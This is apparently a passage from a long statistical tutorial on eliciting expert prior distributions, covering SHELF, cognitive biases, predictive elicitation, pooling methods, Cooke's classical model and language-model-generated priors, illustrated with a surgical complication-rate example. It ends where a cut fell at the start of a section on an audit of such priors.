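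Next, the surgeon reads a dossier of relevant evidence, such as results from other new units, and adds anything missing. The dossier must leave out this unit's 4 complications in 20 patients, because the model will add them later and would otherwise count them twice. The surgeon also needs some training. Brownstein (2018), in *Perspective from the Literature on the Role of Expert Judgment*, distinguishes people who perform a skill well from people who can justify claims about a field, and a superb surgeon may never have compared complication rates between units. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to collect probability judgements by email, the answers showed that the experts had either not read or not understood the written instructions. NICE DSU's *TSD 26*, a British guide to eliciting judgements about long-term survival, adapts SHELF and keeps the dossier, the training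 and a practice exercise.

The questions then follow in a fixed order. The facilitator first asks for a lower and an upper limit outside which the surgeon would be very surprised to find the true rate. Suppose the surgeon says 1% and 35%. The facilitator asks the surgeon to imagine a report that the rate is 36%. If the surgeon would suspect a mistake in the report, the limit can stay where it is; otherwise, it should move outwards. The facilitator then asks for the median, the value that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and the surgeon says 10%. Finally, the surgeon gives the quartiles, 6.5% and 14%, which split the ranges below and above the median into equally likely parts.

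A computer program looks for the Beta distribution that comes closest to these answers. A common criterion is to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (F(qᵢ; a, b) − pᵢ)²

Here qᵢ are the surgeon's three values, pᵢ are the probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 that should lie below them, and F is the probability that Beta(a, b) puts below each value. Adjusting two numbers, a and b, can seldom match three answers exactly, but Beta(3, 25) is close enough, with 25.5%, 51.5% and 75.0% below the three values. The fit does not use the outer limits, which were meant to make the surgeon think about extremes.

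The facilitator now shows the surgeon what the fitted prior implies. It has a median of 9.8% and a 90% interval from about 3% to 21.5%. For the next ten patients, it gives a 38% chance of no serious complication and an 11% chance of three or more. If any of this looks wrong, the surgeon changes an answer and the program fits again. In this example the surgeon accepts the interval. Different answers would have led to a different prior:

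| Median | Quartiles | Fitted prior | Weight in patients | 90% interval | Posterior mean after 4 complications in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% and 14% | Beta(3, 25) | 28 | 3.1% to 21.5% | 14.6% |
| 10% | 8% and 12% | Beta(10, 88) | 98 | 5.7% to 15.6% | 11.9% |
| 10% | 6% and 16% | Beta(2, 15) | 17 | 2.3% to 26.4% | 16.2% |
| 15% | 11% and 19.5% | Beta(5, 27) | 32 | 6.6% to 27.1% | 17.3% |

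Moving each quartile inwards by two percentage points or less shifts the final estimate as much as raising the median from 10% to 15%. Experts and facilitators should therefore give the stated spread at least as much attention as the central value.

Throughout, the facilitator records the definition, the evidence, the answers and the reasons for them. In O'Hagan's own workshop, the group settled on a 20% probability that the rate of long-term conditions would rise by more than 4%, although all but one of its members had individually put the probability at 25% or more. The experts had reasons for keeping the figure when O'Hagan questioned it, but nobody wrote them down, so a later reader cannot tell whether the figure is defensible.

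### How questions distort answers

The best-documented fault in expert judgement is overconfidence. When researchers ask people for intervals that should contain the truth 95% of the time, as few as 65% of the intervals do, according to O'Hagan and to a review by Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*. For a normal prior, an error of that size makes the standard deviation less than half the proper value, so the prior gets more than four times the weight it should. Some of the shortfall may come from the tests, because researchers tend to pick questions with surprising answers. Experts can also give ranges that are too wide if they fear being blamed for a mistake.

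Part of the problem is that people do not distinguish between high probabilities. O'Hagan asked people on a training course to imagine driving a passenger to Heathrow airport, a trip that usually takes 33 minutes. Some gave a time they were 95% confident of beating, and others gave a time they were "almost sure" to beat. Both groups answered about 90 minutes on average. The result comes from one small sample, but it supports SHELF's preference for quartiles, which require only comparisons between equally likely ranges. Some other protocols use the 5th and 95th percentiles, which O'Hagan considers unwise.

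The order of the questions matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to start from an available number and adjust too little. If the surgeon gives a best estimate first and a range afterwards, the range is likely to stay too close to the estimate. O'Hagan measured a related effect over ten courses by asking people about the number of Muslims the 2011 census counted in England and Wales. They gave the probability that the number exceeded 8 million and the probability that it exceeded 2 million, with about 90 people answering in each order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher average probabilities to both questions, and this held in every course apart from a single reversal in one. A facilitator who mentions that the national average is 20% could therefore raise the surgeon's answer before the surgeon has thought about it. In SHELF, the expert supplies all the numbers at this stage,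 and the two limits should pull the median in opposite directions.

Experts also rely on *availability*, judging an event more likely if they can easily recall an example. A surgeon who once worked in a disastrous new unit will remember it better than ten uneventful ones, and a question that opens with "think of a unit that went badly" would strengthen the bias. SHELF's remedy is the dossier, which keeps the uneventful units in view too. O'Hagan recommends it on psychological grounds but gives no measurement of how much it helps.

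SHELF also offers a *roulette* method, in which the expert places counters in about ten bins to show how likely each range of values is. Experts find it easy, but people tend to spread probability evenly over whatever bins they see. In another of O'Hagan's small experiments, participants gave a 7.7% probability to China winning fewer than 60 medals at the next summer Olympics. When the form split that category in two, the probabilities of the two parts added up to 10.4%. Drawing a whole distribution may not cure overconfidence either. Hu and Simmons (2019), in *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, had people predict sports results or other participants' preferences and state their confidence. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who also provided a full distribution usually became more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed.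 The study measured confidence in a prediction, not the width of a range, so it is only indirect evidence against the roulette method.

Other remedies have done better. Asking for two bounds separately can produce better ranges than asking for one interval, and Hu and Simmons (2023) cite the explanation that people then search their memory twice. *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis* found that hypothetical bets were quite effective at correcting a misplaced median. To check a median of 10%, the facilitator might offer the surgeon the same imaginary prize for betting that the rate is above or below that figure. If the surgeon prefers one bet, 10% is not yet the right median for their beliefs.

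SHELF avoids naming values to an individual expert because they act as anchors, but this may encourage overprecision. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* compared three remedies under two ways of asking. The most effective combination was a *fixed-value* protocol, in which the facilitator names values and the expert gives the probabilities, followed by automatic stretching of the distribution's tails. Experiments on complete protocols could resolve this conflict, but O'Hagan notes that researchers have thought them impractical with genuine experts. Much of the psychological evidence comes from students and other non-experts answering isolated questions.

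### Asking about parameters or about data

The surgeon's complication rate is a parameter with an obvious meaning, so the facilitator can ask about it directly. Statisticians call this approach *structural* elicitation. In *predictive* elicitation, the expert describes data that the model might produce, and the analyst works back to the parameters. If the unit's model includes age, for example, the surgeon could say how many complications to expect among 100 patients aged 50 and among 100 aged 80. From answers of 5 and 15, the analyst can work out that the odds of a complication rise by a factor of about 1.5 per decade, without asking the surgeon to think about odds.

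Hartmann, Agiashvili and colleagues (2020) set out a general procedure for this in *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution*. For the surgical unit, the procedure works as follows.

1. The analyst chooses a model and a family of priors but leaves the settings of the prior, λ, open. Here the data are the number of complications in ten patients, the prior is Beta(a, b), and λ stands for a and b.
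2. The analyst divides the possible data into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out, and the expert gives each a probability. Suppose the surgeon gives 40% to no complications, 30% to one, 20% to two and 10% to three or more.
3. For any λ, the analyst calculates the model's own probabilities for the same categories. They come from the *prior predictive distribution*, the data the model expects before it has seen any: p(y | λ) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ | λ) dθ. The method treats the expert's answers as imprecise readings of these probabilities.
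4. A computer searches for the λ that makes the expert's answers most probable.
5. The analyst checks the match with a number α, which is roughly (n − 1) / (2 × KL). Here n is the number of categories and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the expert's.

The Beta(3, 25) prior gives the four categories probabilities of 38%, 33%, 18% and 11%, and its α is about 400. The flat prior gives three or more complications a probability of 73%, and its α is close to 1. A low α would mean that no prior in the chosen family can express the expert's beliefs, or that the model is unsuitable for the purpose.

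But predictive questions can leave the strength of a prior almost undetermined. Beta(30, 250) has the same mean as Beta(3, 25) but carries as much weight as data from 280 patients, rather than 28. Its four probabilities are all within about eight percentage points of the surgeon's, and few people can judge probabilities that finely. A question about a single patient could not distinguish the two priors, since both give 10.7%. Questions about much larger groups could, but they amount to asking for the rate itself. The direct question is therefore better for the surgical unit.

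The balance changes when parameters have no everyday meaning. Hartmann and colleagues asked five doctoral students in computer science for priors on a model of human growth. The students gave probabilities for boys' and men's heights at four ages, and also judged the model's parameters directly. For the one student whose results the paper gives in detail, the priors from the height questions had an α of 6.9, against 1.2 for the direct ones. The mean for a parameter describing height in adolescence was 162.8 cm from the height questions and 129.1 cm from the direct judgement, while a fit to real data gives 162.9 cm. For one growth-rate parameter, the direct judgement matched the fitted value of 1.2, while the height questions gave 3.3. All five students felt more comfortable judging heights. However, everyone knows roughly how tall people are, and a test with five statistically trained students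 is weak evidence of how well the method would work with other experts, such as surgeons.

The elicito package extends this approach by letting an analyst combine different kinds of answers. Bockting and Bürkner define a total loss,

L(λ) = Σ wₘ × Dₘ(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

where t̂ₘ is one of the expert's answers, tₘ(λ) is the matching figure simulated from the model, D measures the gap and w sets how much that answer counts. The program adjusts λ in small steps to reduce the loss. An expert could give quartiles for a parameter, for the outcomes of a group of patients and for the share of variation that the model explains, all in one analysis. The analyst can also drop the assumption of a standard family such as Beta and let a neural network learn the joint shape of the prior.

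Because many priors may fit the same answers, the package repeats the search from different starting points. Bockting and Bürkner ran it five times in a demonstration with made-up answers. With independent priors from standard families, almost every setting came out similar across runs. With the flexible joint prior, every run reproduced the expert's answers, and the priors had similar centres but considerably different widths, which a single run would not have shown. Bockting and Bürkner recommend going through the alternatives with the expert, asking further questions if some are implausible, and otherwise choosing one or averaging them.

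### Inferring a prior from past decisions

An expert who struggles with probabilities may still have made thousands of decisions that depended on them. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, propose recovering the prior from those decisions. The expert doesn't have to learn any statistics, and the decisions had real consequences, unlike answers to hypothetical questions.

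They applied the method to *recidivism*, the chance that a released prisoner commits another crime. Their data covered 9,580 first interviews before the New York State parole board, which granted parole in 2,618 cases. They trained a Bayesian logistic regression to predict the board's decision from the prisoner's age, gender, ethnicity, crime and sentence. For a new prisoner, the analyst draws 100 sets of coefficients from the posterior, calculates the probability of refusal under each, and fits a Beta distribution to the 100 results. The analyst then treats this distribution as the board's prior for reoffending, assuming that the board refuses parole when it expects another crime.

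The model predicted about 79.5% of decisions correctly on cases it had not seen, a modest gain over the roughly 73% achieved by always predicting refusal. For a 34-year-old convicted of burglary, whom the board released, the resulting distribution was roughly Beta(74, 266), with a mean of 22%. For a 29-year-old convicted of drink- or drug-driving, whom it kept in prison, the distribution was about Beta(1181, 7). Taken literally, this is a 99.4% chance of reoffending, with as much certainty as nearly 1,200 observations would give.

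The board was probably not so sure. The probability of refusal equals the probability of reoffending only under special conditions. For example, this method would suggest that a surgeon who books an intensive-care bed for every patient with a risk of complications above 5% expects complications in all of them. The width of the distribution is also a doubtful measure of the expert's uncertainty, because it shrinks as the analyst collects more past decisions, even if the expert is just as unsure about each case.

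Another objection is that the method copies any prejudice in the decisions. When Falconer and colleagues changed only a prisoner's recorded ethnicity, the inferred prior clearly changed. Removing ethnicity from the model lowered its accuracy to 78.3%, whereas removing age or gender made less difference. Ethnicity may stand in for something else the board knew, such as a prisoner's social circumstances, but the tables do not show whether it does. Deleting the ethnicity column does not reliably remove the prejudice, because other columns can carry the same information. Falconer and colleagues note that COMPAS, an American tool for scoring defendants' risk, was more likely to rate Black people as high-risk although ethnicity was not among its inputs.

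The same model can expose a prejudice that an interview would miss, and the analyst could show the result to the board before anyone uses the prior. Falconer and colleagues also suggest correcting the prior against known outcomes where they exist. For parole, those outcomes are incomplete because they cover only the prisoners whom the board released, and only the crimes for which they were caught.

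## Combining the judgements of several experts

A parole board combines its members' views by voting, but a hospital that questions its experts one at a time has to combine their answers itself. Suppose an anaesthetist who has also worked in several new surgical units expects a complication rate of about 25%, well above the surgeon's 10.7%. Because the model needs a single prior, the hospital could ask the two to talk until they agree, or it could use *pooling*, which combines several distributions into one with a formula.

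It is seldom possible to ask only the better expert, because nobody can tell in advance who that is. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) report in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that neither credentials nor colleagues' recommendations predict how well someone judges uncertain facts, and that the combined view of a diverse group tends to be better than that of one eminent individual. The usual advice is to use a panel of four to ten experts. A single outlier can distort the result in a panel of fewer than five, and each extra member beyond twelve adds very little.

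### Agreement through discussion

In the group form of SHELF, the experts first judge alone, then discuss the question until they settle on one distribution. If they cannot agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. Discussion brings out evidence and misunderstandings that no formula can find, but it also allows a senior member to dominate. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) warns that seeking consensus can also make the final distribution artificially narrow.

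The *Delphi* method lets experts exchange views without meeting. Each expert answers privately. The facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them, and each expert may revise their answer. The rounds continue until the answers converge, but convergence has no settled definition. Soares and colleagues found that studies eliciting single values have counted anything from 51% to 80% agreement as consensus. Convergence is also weak evidence of accuracy, since an expert who moves towards the group merely because others hold that view adds no information.

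The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi avoids having to define consensus by fixing the number of rounds and averaging the experts' final distributions. One team used it to ask three melanoma specialists how often a certain type of the cancer would spread within a given time. The specialists answered, saw one another's anonymous judgements and reasons, and answered again. The team then averaged their second answers.

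### Investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate

The IDEA protocol, named for its four steps (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), combines Delphi's private answers with open discussion. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. The experts first investigate the question and answer it alone. They then see everyone's answers under code names and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks, for example, what could make the true value very high or very low. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these using a formula. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

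For quantities, IDEA uses a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your two limits?

Experts choose their own confidence level because, in an earlier experiment, this made them less overconfident than a fixed level did. The analyst then rescales the answers so that they are comparable. If B is the best guess, L and U are the limits, C is the stated confidence and S is the level chosen for everyone, the new limits are

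B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose the anaesthetist gives a lowest value of 15%, a highest of 35% and a best estimate of 25%, and is 70% confident in the interval. Rescaled to 80% confidence, the interval runs from 13.6% to 36.4%, which is close to the 80% interval of Beta(6, 18). The rescaling is only a rough way to compare answers, so experts should change the new interval in the second round if it does not match their beliefs. For the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the question about confidence, because few people can say how confident they are in a degree of belief.

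The discussion can make a group's estimate more accurate. In one example, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef in the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people revised their answers and the mean fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. Using the median would also have limited the outlier's effect, but it would not have revealed why one expert's answer was so different.

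In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which predicted 14 reef measurements, such as water temperature and turtle strandings. The pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and second-round answers were better for both. This improvement may not be due to discussion alone, since participants had also seen one another's figures and had time to think again. Hanea and colleagues note that experts in IDEA studies tend to keep their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them, which suggests that conformity is not the main cause of the improvement.

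### IDEA in AI risk modelling

Experts can also use IDEA to estimate risks that have hardly any track record. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate how much language models add to the danger of cyberattacks. They split an attack scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the resulting damage. Experts then estimate these quantities for AI systems of different ability. A typical question is how likely a criminal group is to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task is the hardest its language model can solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss the answers with skilled forecasters who probe their reasoning, and answer again.

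The procedure can take up to a month of part-time work per scenario from people who know both AI and cybersecurity, so Murray and colleagues also tried panels made of language models. To combine the human answers, a computer picks one expert at random, with an equal chance for each, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's distributions, calculates the total risk, and repeats this many times. This keeps each expert's answers together, so that a pessimist's high estimate of the number of attackers goes with the same pessimist's high estimate of their chance of success. Mixing answers from different experts would let optimism and pessimism cancel out and make the total risk look more certain than it is.

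Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may reflect personal biases, and that the model leaves out some links between quantities, such as that more people might attempt an attack if success became more likely. There are also few real incidents to check the results against.

### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Choosing an expert at random in this way produces a *linear pool*, which is a weighted average of the experts' distributions:

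p(θ) = w₁p₁(θ) + … + wₖpₖ(θ)

The weights add up to one. A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the distributions instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^w₁ × … × pₖ(θ)^wₖ

Suppose one expert's belief about a quantity is Normal(0, 1), with mean 0 and variance 1, and another's is Normal(2, 1). With equal weights, the linear pool has a mean of 1. Its variance is 2, of which 1 is the experts' own uncertainty and 1 comes from the distance between each expert's mean and the joint mean. In the logarithmic pool with weight w on each expert, the logarithm of the density is, apart from a constant,

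−(w/2) × [θ² + (θ − 2)²] = −w × [(θ − 1)² + 1]

This is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/(2w). The variance is therefore 1 with half weights and 0.5 with unit weights.

| Pool | Mean | Variance | When the choice makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, half weights | 1 | 2 | Either expert may be right, and nobody knows which |
| Logarithmic, half weights | 1 | 1 | The experts draw on the same evidence |
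| Logarithmic, unit weights | 1 | 0.5 | Each expert has separate evidence |

Unit weights are equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to two independent measurements, starting from a flat prior. If the two experts trained at the same hospital and read the same studies, this counts their common evidence twice. Half weights avoid this, and two identical opinions then produce the same opinion with no gain in confidence. Between these extremes, if the experts' errors are normal and have a correlation of ρ, the appropriate weight on each is 1/(1 + ρ). The linear pool requires no assumption about independence because it does not accumulate evidence, so agreement between the experts never makes it narrower than their average.

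Correlated errors also limit how much a large panel can contribute. If every pair of experts has errors that correlate at 0.3, ten experts carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that figure above 3.3. The correlation is hard to estimate from a few questions. Discussion can increase it, and Hanea and colleagues found little evidence on whether the benefits of talking outweigh this loss of independence. The risk of losing independence is the main reason for collecting private answers before anyone speaks.

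For the surgical unit, the three pools combine the surgeon's Beta(3, 25) with the anaesthetist's Beta(6, 18) as follows.

| Pool | Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Mean after 4 complications in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, half weights | 17.9% | 10.2 points | 19.6% |
| Logarithmic, half weights | 17.3% | 7.3 points | 18.5% |
| Logarithmic, unit weights | 16.0% | 5.1 points | 17.1% |

The results from the unit's 20 patients were more likely under the anaesthetist's prior than under the surgeon's, so they also reduce the surgeon's weight in the linear pool from 50% to 39%. The hospital must therefore pool the priors before it adds the data. If it updated each expert's prior separately and then averaged the two posteriors equally, it would get 18.7% instead of 19.6%. The order makes no difference with the logarithmic pool at weights of one half, which is one of the main arguments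 for using it.

A drawback of the logarithmic pool is that a single expert can rule out a possibility for the whole group. If the surgeon assigns zero probability to rates above 30%, the pool does too, however strongly the anaesthetist disagrees. The linear pool rules out a possibility only if every expert with a positive weight does.

### Averaging the experts' percentiles

Many analysts do neither and instead average the experts' medians and limits. For the two normal distributions this gives Normal(1, 1), the same as the logarithmic pool with half weights. The result can be absurd when experts disagree sharply. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another whose interval runs from 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives an interval from 5 to 6,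 which both experts think is unlikely to contain the true value.

Averaging percentiles also performs badly on real panels. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, cite tests that rejected the averaged percentiles as statistically inaccurate at the 5% level for 18 of 33 expert panels. Pooling the distributions first is better even for a single best estimate. Across 570 predictions, Cooke and colleagues found that the average of the experts' medians was about 1.46 times as far from the true value as the median of an equally weighted linear pool. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues acknowledge the contrary evidence but still recommend averaging percentiles in the IDEA protocol because it is quick, participants understand it and it requires no assumption about the shape of a distribution.

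### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights are easy to defend, but they give a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, now known as the *classical model*, that bases the weights on a test. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer about ten *calibration questions* from their own field. The analyst knows the true answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts do not. A surgeon might estimate last year's complication rates at ten other hospitals. For every question, the experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

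The *statistical accuracy* score measures whether the true answers fall where they should. For an accurate expert, 5% of them should lie below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. If sᵢ are the shares that the analyst observes, pᵢ the expected shares and N the number of questions, the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

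2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is a P value for the hypothesis that the expert's percentiles are right, so a low score is bad.

The *information* score rewards precision. For each question, the analyst takes a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value, and calculates

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of that range between one percentile and the next. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and narrower answers score higher. The analyst averages this score over the questions.

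An expert's weight is proportional to accuracy times information, but it drops to zero if accuracy is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the calibration questions. In the long run, experts can expect the highest score by stating what they really believe. The weights then go into a linear pool. Suppose three surgeons answer ten questions and a cut-off of 0.05 works best:

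| Surgeon | True answers outside the 90% interval | Accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 80% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 20% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0% |

The accuracy figures are based on misses being split equally above and below the interval, and the remaining answers equally above and below the median. Surgeon C is four times as informative as surgeon A but would receive less than 1% of the weight even without a cut-off. Within a panel, accuracy scores vary by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores seldom vary more than a few-fold. How informative experts are therefore matters mainly among those who are reasonably accurate.

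### Whether performance weights work on new questions

Between 2006 and March 2015, organisations including the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned 33 independent studies that used the classical model, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert Elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. The performance-weighted pool scored higher than the equally weighted one on the product of accuracy and information in all but one study, and its score was on average more than three times as high.

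This comparison is *in-sample*, which means that it uses the same questions to set the weights and to test them. This makes the weights look better than they are. The ideal test would compare the pools on the questions of interest, but the answers to those rarely become known. In their 2017 study, Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the calibration questions, tested them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over every possible 80/20 split.

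Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would have a probability of about 0.001. But the advantage shrank to a factor of about 1.4, and it came entirely from precision, because the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less statistically accurate.

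Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, again with a lower average accuracy score (0.43 against 0.54). The researchers consider this loss modest, since a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5, and worth accepting for much narrower intervals. Someone mainly worried about intervals that miss the truth could reasonably prefer equal weights. The gain was also larger in studies where performance weighting gave the best expert all the weight, in effect choosing one expert rather than combining several. In those studies its score was about 2.0 times that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the others.

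Other researchers had found less favourable results on older studies. Robert Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, and demonstrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts deserve the same weight, and the pool gives each result a probability of 0.5. Removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the pool's probability of tails falls to 0.32 when it has to predict the missing tail. Removing a head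 has the opposite effect, so the pool does worse on every toss. Over ten tosses, its likelihood falls to about 1% of its original value, although the experts have not changed. Using 80% of the questions to set the weights and 20% to test them reduces this problem but leaves only two or three test questions in a typical study.

In a different test, Cooke and colleagues examined whether experts really differ. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. They take this as evidence against equal weights, but the inference goes too far, because experts can differ in lasting ways even if ten or fifteen questions are too few to identify the best one. In a study of ice sheets with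 16 questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one division of the questions, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of the weight, depending on the division.

The evidence favours performance weights on average, for questions like those in the test. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote the largest validation studies, so independent replication would be valuable. Hanea and colleagues say that the calibration questions must resemble the real ones, and that there is little research on what makes a good one. A surgeon who can estimate other hospitals' past complication rates may not be able to predict the effect of a new technique. When good calibration questions are unavailable, equal weights are the safer choice. Hanea and colleagues advise against weights based on self-ratings, peer ratings or citations, which have done poorly in tests.

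### When to keep disagreement visible

A pooled distribution can hide that a decision depends on which expert is right. Suppose the hospital pauses any unit with an expected complication rate above 20%. After the first 20 patients, all three pools in the surgical example are below that threshold. The surgeon's posterior is also below it, at 14.6%, but the anaesthetist's is above it, at 22.7%. The medical director needs to see both experts' figures. If both were on the same side of the threshold, the choice of pool would hardly matter.

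Before reporting a disagreement, the facilitator should check that it is real. The anaesthetist may have counted minor complications that the surgeon left out, in which case a clearer definition will resolve the difference better than any formula. If the experts still differ because they hold rival theories, the average of their estimates may be impossible under either theory. Hanea and colleagues note that some researchers then prefer to give decision-makers separate estimates, one for each school of thought.

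Disagreement can also show where more research would help. Murray and colleagues suggest first investigating the expert disagreements that most affect the total risk. Soares and colleagues regard consensus methods as less suitable for deciding whether to commission further studies, because these methods can remove the differences that the studies would address. Even when a model requires a single prior, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend publishing each expert's final estimate beside the pooled one.

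## Language models as a source of priors

Many teams have no panel of experts to question. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study usually takes three to four months. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 specialists, also describes expert judgement as slow and costly to collect. A large language model is trained on much of the published literature and can answer the same questions in seconds. Researchers have tried several ways of turning its answers into priors.

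### Asking for a mean and a spread

In the simplest method, the analyst describes the study and its features and asks the language model for a normal prior on each coefficient. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) also asked for a reason for every number, and for two sets of priors, one moderately and one weakly informative. They tested versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on two datasets, one on heart disease and one on the strength of concrete. All three models got the direction of every association right, but the widths of their priors were less reliable. For heart disease, each model expressed more confidence in its moderately informative set, but the weakly informative sets from Claude and Gemini agreed better with the data. ChatGPT's weakly informative set was so wide that it added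 almost no information.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, combine the answers to many versions of the question:

1. The analyst writes a role for the language model and a description of the task. A language model rephrases each of them ten times.
2. Pairing every role with every description gives 100 prompts. Each prompt asks for a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ for every coefficient.
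3. The 100 answers for a coefficient form a mixture, p(θ) = Σ πₖ × Normal(θ | μₖ, σₖ²), which is a linear pool. The weights πₖ are random and add up to one.
4. Ordinary statistical software updates this prior with the real data.

The language model has no part in the last step, and two findings support leaving it out. Capstick and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict outcomes directly, and its predictions were poor even when the prompt contained the exact formula, y = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) likewise found that language models answering without a reasoning step did not update probabilities accurately.

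Capstick and colleagues tested the method on one artificial and five clinical datasets. The most informative test used private records, which the language models could not have memorised, to detect urinary tract infections from home sensors. The records contained 371 labelled days from 78 people with dementia. With the elicited priors, the model needed about 15 labels to reach the peak accuracy that a standard normal prior reached 220 days later in the study. Clinicians can also contribute knowledge without stating a probability. When the researchers added plain sentences from experts to the prompt, for example that people with an infection wake more often at night, the priors moved in the expected direction. Accuracy rose only slightly, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had already identified these relationships.

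### Generating synthetic data

Gouk and Gao (2024) ask a language model for example cases instead of coefficients. According to Capstick and colleagues, the language model invents feature values for imaginary patients and then predicts an outcome for each one. A regression model learns from both the imaginary and the real patients, so the imaginary patients act as a prior, much like the 28 that represent the surgeon's experience.

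If a public dataset was in the language model's training text, the model may reproduce real records instead of generating imaginary patients, including records that the researchers have set aside for testing. The method would then look better than it is. AutoElicit gave more informative priors than this method on the private infection data, where memorised records could not help.

### A panel of simulated experts

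Lorenz and Fritz replace the whole Delphi panel with a language model, which answers as five experts with different written personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. The rounds follow the usual Delphi pattern, except that the model also writes the mediator's summaries. The panel's estimate is the mean or median of the final answers.

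Lorenz and Fritz tested the accuracy of such estimates against the known success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. The simulated experts estimated a missing result after seeing the others. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. However, the test used a single round of answers, so it is evidence for the language models' knowledge but not for the Delphi procedure.

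Lorenz and Fritz could compare the full procedure's estimates only with those of human panels. In one earlier study, two human panels judged how much language models would help criminals develop malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 came within 5.0 points of one of them, and the one simulated with Claude within 12.8. The simulated panels agreed less well with the human panel on how much the ice sheets would contribute to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming. Both gave about 65 mm, while the human panel gave 120 mm.

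The simulated experts' written reasons helped to find a badly worded question. When asked how large a ransom payment would be, most of them started from the average payment multiplied by the chance that any payment would be made. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel for one question would have been much harder.

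### The Zou and Liu audit

Capstick and colleagues compared their priors with a standard normal prior, which is fairly easy to beat. The November 2026 audit by Zou and Liu used stronger competitors, including ridge regression and two *empirical Bayes* methods, which centre every coefficient on zero and use the data to set how strongly to pull it there. The audit also included a flat prior and the *horseshoe*, which pulls small effects strongly towards zero but leaves large ones almost unchanged.

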